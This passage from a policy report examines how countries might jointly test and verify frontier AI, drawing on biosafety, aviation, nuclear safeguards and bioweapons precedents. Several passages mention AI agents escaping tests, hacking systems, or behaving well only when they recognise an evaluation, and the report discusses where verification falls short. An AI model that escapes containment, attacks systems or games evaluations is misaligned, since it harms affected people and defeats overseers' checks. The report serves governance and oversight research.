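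Aviation's penalty for poor oversight is harder to reproduce for AI. An airline must land somewhere, so foreign governments can always turn it away. A government could ban the sale of AI models from countries with weak oversight, but this would hurt its own businesses and would not prevent misuse of the models elsewhere.

### Can countries agree on a method before they agree on acceptable risk?

All three cases suggest that they can. The table separates what countries settled together from what each still decides.

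| System | What countries agreed on | What each country decides | Leading states outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartagena Protocol | Steps of a risk assessment and consent before import | Whether to allow the import | United States, Canada, Argentina, Australia |
| Mutual Acceptance of Data | Test methods, laboratory practice and acceptance of data | Whether to restrict the chemical | China |
| ICAO | Safety standards and audit questions | What overall level of safety performance to aim for | None |

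The Network can therefore do useful work on shared tests even though governments never produced the thresholds they discussed in Seoul. But in these cases, agreement on a method has not led to agreement on acceptable risk. More than twenty years after the Protocol took effect, its parties still decide separately which modified crops to allow. These precedents do not support the hope that joint testing will gradually produce a common AI threshold.

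Disagreements about risk can also resurface as disagreements about how to assess it. Brazil objected to voluntary guidance because it expected stricter assessments to reduce trade. AI testers could face the same problem with technical questions, such as how much extra training an assessor should give an open-weight model before testing it. The answer could determine whether a company may release the model.

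Asilomar is a partial exception, since the scientists agreed at the same meeting on containment levels and on a few experiments that nobody should do yet. They did not need a numerical limit to rule out these experiments because the danger was so clear. Governments could similarly agree on a few red lines for AI while work on the tests continues.

### Can a procedure work without every leading state?

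The Protocol and the chemicals system both work without some leading countries, if "work" means that members follow the procedure and benefit from it. Importing countries can demand an assessment of American seed although the United States has not joined the Protocol, and companies save money on tests although China is outside the chemicals data system. ICAO provides no evidence on whether an agreement can work without leading countries, because all the leading aviation states belong to it.

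Outsiders cooperate with these two systems because they want to sell to the members. The same should hold for AI models that companies sell openly. A group of countries with large markets could agree on an evaluation, require it before sale, and expect American and Chinese developers to comply or give up those customers. The EU already does something similar alone. None of the autumn texts makes market access depend on a shared evaluation, and the countries behind them would have more influence if they added that condition.

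But members cannot use market access to control what happens before a sale. A modified seed that stays in an American greenhouse threatens nobody in Kenya, but an AI agent that escapes from a test in California can break into a computer in Nairobi the same day, even if its developer never planned to sell it there. A procedure that leaves out the developer's own government is therefore much weaker against that danger, however many other countries join.

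## Could an international body verify the assessments, as inspectors do for nuclear material?

An international body could check some claims about frontier AI now, such as roughly how much computing power a data centre has. Checking what the chips compute would take several more years of work where governments distrust each other. Even then, inspectors could confirm that a company had tested its model as it said, but they could not prove that the model was safe. Nuclear inspectors have a big advantage because they look for a physical material that is hard to make and nobody can copy.

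### Three tasks for one institution

At the end of the Call for Control of September 2026, the leaders ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. The quotations are from the text published by the President of Finland.

To set standards, the institution would need technical staff and a way to revise tests without every government having to ratify the change. Governments would also need to agree on thresholds, which they haven't done yet. For verification, the institution would need a legal right of access to companies or their computers, qualified inspectors, and a way to keep what the inspectors learn secret. The leaders wrote "enable", so the institution might only approve national testing bodies and leave the inspections to them.

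Convening states is the easiest task, but someone must have a duty to alert them. If a company found that its new model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, it would tell its government, inspectors would confirm that the result came from the model it planned to release, and other governments would meet within days. The leaders did not say what those governments could decide. An institution could start convening states before it had any inspectors by relying on companies' own reports, but states might spend the first meeting arguing about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

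### How nuclear inspectors work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and other members promise to share civilian nuclear technology. States without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the agency. Inspectors compare the declarations with each plant's records, measure the material and take samples. If a plant should hold 100 kg of plutonium and they find 90 kg, the state has to explain the difference.

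Inspection effort depends on the "significant quantity", which the IAEA defines as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear ..." (quoted in Moore, 2025, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*). It is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. Inspectors aim to visit often enough that a state cannot divert this much between visits. In a simplified example, if a state could divert at most 2 kg of plutonium a month from a plant, inspectors would have to visit at least every four months.

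The IAEA's plutonium figure is partly political. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg because it makes different assumptions about who might build a bomb. Moore estimates that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it adopted the lower figure, and the agency is already short of money. The IAEA has still been able to plan inspections using a disputed figure, and the uranium figures date from 1980.

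### What Iraq changed

In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was inspecting the country's declared sites. Some of the work took place in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*. The programme came to light only in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War. In IAEA Bulletin's *Arms Control & Verification* (1997), the historian David Fischer points out that Iraq had used plants that nobody was watching, rather than cheating the agency's measurements of declared material.

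The UN Security Council then let the agency enter any place in Iraq and question anyone at any time. Inspectors made more than 1,000 inspections at over 200 sites in six years. Few states that had not lost a war would accept such terms, so the agency's members agreed on milder ones. In the early 1990s, its board confirmed that the agency could request special inspections of undeclared sites, and gave it more information to help it decide where to look. Unannounced visits and environmental sampling, which can detect traces of undeclared work, followed in 1995. A model protocol of 1997 added broader declarations and access to more places.

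Each state decides whether to accept this protocol. By June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had brought it into force (IAEA, 2025). The European Union (2026) considers the protocol indispensable for assurance that a state has no undeclared nuclear material.

Even with wider rights, inspectors depend on the state's cooperation. In 1992, inspectors noticed that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. When they demanded a special inspection, North Korea refused, and the agency could only report the refusal to the Security Council. South Africa, which had dismantled its weapons before joining the treaty, opened its sites and records, and inspectors found no sign that its declaration was incomplete. War can also stop inspections. The agency ceased its verification work in Iran when Israel's attacks began in June 2025, as IAEA (2025) reported to its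 board.

An undeclared large training run would be the AI equivalent of Iraq's hidden plants. An institution that examined only the models companies chose to submit would repeat the IAEA's early mistake of inspecting only what states declared.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975. It has 189 members but no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). The Soviet Union helped write the convention, joined it, and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for years.

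Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to add verification. States would have declared certain laboratories and production plants, and an international organisation could have visited them and investigated suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed. The United States argued that the inspections would not catch violators but would expose biodefence secrets and companies' confidential information.

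Biology is also hard to inspect. A facility can use much the same equipment to make vaccines or weapons, and a tiny sample can grow into a large quantity, so inspectors have no threshold amount equivalent to the 8 kg used for plutonium. AI resembles biology in both respects, and its developers have the same worry about trade secrets.

On 7 December 2026 António Guterres told members of the Biological Weapons Convention that it still had no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). He also credited it with helping to prevent a catastrophe for more than 50 years. The ban makes such weapons illegitimate, and few governments would admit to having them, but a government that suspects a violation cannot send inspectors. A red line for AI without verification would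 likewise make crossing it illegitimate but provide no inspectors to investigate suspected violations.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Computing power is the AI input most like nuclear material. *Verification of Frontier AI* (UN Scientific Advisory Board, 2025) points out that training the most capable models takes large data centres, which outsiders can detect, and chips, which they can count. One company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

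Inspectors could use a chip count much as nuclear inspectors use a significant quantity. With round, invented figures, a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would do about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ in a day. A data centre with 10,000 of these chips would need about 290 days to reach a limit of 10²⁶ operations, so a visit every six months would be frequent enough to catch the run before it finished. The significant quantity for plutonium can stay the same for decades because the material's properties don't change, but governments might lower the computing limit if developers learned to get the same capability from fewer operations. If the limit fell to 10²⁵, the data centre would reach it in 29 days, and inspectors would have to visit about ten times as often.

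The count also shows only what a data centre could have done. Inspectors can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, and enrichment well above what a power plant needs suggests a weapon. A chip, however, looks the same whether it was used to train a weapons model or to translate novels. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* points out that computations in a data centre leave no physical trace for a visitor to find.

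The comparison with nuclear material mostly fails once a model has been trained. A trained model is a file that is very easy to copy. An inspector who finds the declared file in place learns nothing about other copies, whereas plutonium in a sealed store cannot also be somewhere else. Most uses of a frontier model are civilian, and a hospital and a criminal may use the same one. Technology Policy Institute's *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* concludes that this combination of wide uses, easy copying and rapid progress does not fit templates from other dangerous technologies. That seems right for models already in circulation, but less so for training, which still takes place in buildings full of expensive chips.

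### Proposals for an AI body

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compared three models for governing AI: preventing its spread, verifying that states follow common rules, and giving one international body a monopoly. They thought it was too early to say which was most feasible, but found steps that would help under all three. Most proposals since then have combined verification with some limit on training.

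Under one of the more modest schemes, described by the UN's science advisers, a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The company providing the chips would check that the developer had done so before granting access. At first the scheme would apply only to large training runs. The advisers consider it technically feasible.

An article in War on the Rocks, a defence policy website, goes further and proposes national laws requiring AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that reveal any tampering. A secretariat run jointly by the participating states would compare reports of chip use with chip inventories. If the two did not match, it could ask for managed access, in which inspectors see enough to settle the question while the host shields unrelated secrets. The states would agree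 in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

The strictest proposal would stop the most advanced AI development. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk based on research at MIRI, proposes that an international body enforce a ban on large-scale training and restrict some research. Penalties could include sanctions and the destruction of infrastructure. The speaker concedes that it would be difficult to distinguish dangerous AI work from harmless work.

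#### The appeal from AI company staff

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, employees of frontier AI companies published an appeal called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026). They worried that AI could design its own successors faster than people can understand or control them.

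The appeal had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by early August. A copy of the first day's list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) shows 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Almost a quarter were anonymous. Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed by name.

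The signatories asked only for the ability to slow down. Companies want a neutral party to verify that everyone is slowing down together, because a company that slows down alone can be overtaken, according to experts cited by Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers*. On 4 June, before the signatories' request, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

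The appeal is good evidence that people who build frontier models think verification is missing, but much weaker evidence of what they would accept. The text is short, names no institution, and attracted signatories who disagree with each other (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research before capabilities outstrip control*, 2026).

#### Restraint between the United States and China

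Martin and Kelly argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Just Security, 2026) that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. They present their plan in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security, 2026).

Whether restraint is rational depends partly on how confident each side is that the other will hold back. Suppose that each country gets 5 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 3 and the country it leaves behind gets 0. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. The expected payoffs are:

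holding back = 5p

racing = 3p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 2p

Holding back is better if p is above one third. But if the country left behind gets −5 instead of 0, p has to be above three quarters. Verification helps by raising p, and the more a government fears falling behind, the more reliable the verification has to be.

### Which techniques exist now?

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assesses which agreements governments could verify. They could already verify an agreement to pool chips or money for a shared project. They can't yet verify rules about what data centres may compute, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. The researchers were much more pessimistic about AI in weapons, where states are least willing to allow inspections.

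Their main idea would let a company prove to a foreign government that its model passed a test, without showing the government the model or showing the company the test:

1. The company's data centre produces a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters that identifies the exact model without revealing its contents.
2. The company sends the model in encrypted form to a neutral data centre, which both governments have built and guard together.
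3. The neutral centre checks the model against the string. A match proves that it is the same model.
4. The foreign government's secret test runs on the model, and only the result comes out.

Both governments would first have to inspect the computers involved and then keep monitoring them. The table, based on the two reports, lists the main techniques and how ready each one is.

| Technique | What it could show | How ready it is |
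|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and other intelligence | Rough size of data centres and their power supply | In use |
| Audits and interviews with staff | Whether a company followed its stated procedures | Available, but needs access and trust |
| Notices before large training runs | Who is training a large model, and where | Feasible, but needs laws |
| Confidential computing, which shields data while a chip processes it | Result of an agreed test on a private model | Available on some leading chips, but perhaps not secure against every state |
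| Meters on power and data connections | Energy use and communication between chips | Perhaps months to build; cost and difficulty at scale unknown |
| Neutral data centre | Results of highly sensitive tests | Still a research project |
| New verification features inside chips | Potentially any property of a computation | Years away, if feasible |

Experts disagree most about the last row. The UN's advisers report estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

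All these techniques verify facts about computers, procedures or test results, but they do not improve the tests themselves. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the result certified at the neutral data centre will be misleading. The advisers also note that current methods for studying a model's inner workings are too weak to verify them reliably, so an inspector cannot reliably detect bad intentions by examining the model itself.

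### Objections and replies

The fear of espionage helped end the biological weapons talks and would be at least as strong for AI. An inspector who saw how a leading company trains its models could take home knowledge worth billions, and even the location of a data centre may reveal something about a country's military plans. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors see less of it. A neutral data centre would also help if nobody could break into it. Until engineers can show that such a centre is secure, governments will probably accept checks on chip numbers and procedures long before they hand over a model.

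Some people worry more about the institution's power. The UN's advisers discuss a licensing system under which only certified developers from participating countries could use large amounts of computing power. Countries would have a strong reason to join, but whoever controlled the licences could decide who builds advanced AI. The nuclear system limits this danger by dividing the work. Inspectors report what they find, the agency's board decides whether a state has broken its agreement, and the Security Council decides how to respond. An AI institution could work the same way, although the United States and China could each veto any penalty against themselves.

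Negotiation is also slow. The IAEA's members took six years to agree on the model protocol after Iraq's secret nuclear programme was exposed. Twenty-eight years after that agreement, 47 states with safeguards agreements still had no such protocol in force. Frontier models change within months. But engineers can develop verification tools before diplomats agree on a treaty, and those tools can change what diplomats can agree on. Harack and colleagues give the example of new ways to verify missiles, which helped the United States and the Soviet Union conclude their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range weapons.

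That treaty is also a better precedent than the IAEA for the hardest problem, a refusal by the United States or China. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons, and the five nuclear powers it recognises accept limited ones voluntarily. An AI institution would have to inspect the countries leading in AI. Under the 1987 treaty, the two leading nuclear powers did accept inspection, and American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites.

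American officials have rejected new global governance of AI, and China prefers looser coordination through the UN. Some analysts think refusal is correct. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, stress how much AI could add to a state's power, which is why both countries are investing heavily in it. More reliable inspections will not persuade a government to give up its lead if it expects to win the race and values the lead above all. The War on the Rocks article accepts that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where none exists.

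The two governments could still start small, by using the incident channel they agreed on in September to notify each other of their largest training runs. This would require no inspectors on either side's territory, and each government could use its own satellites to check part of what the other reported.
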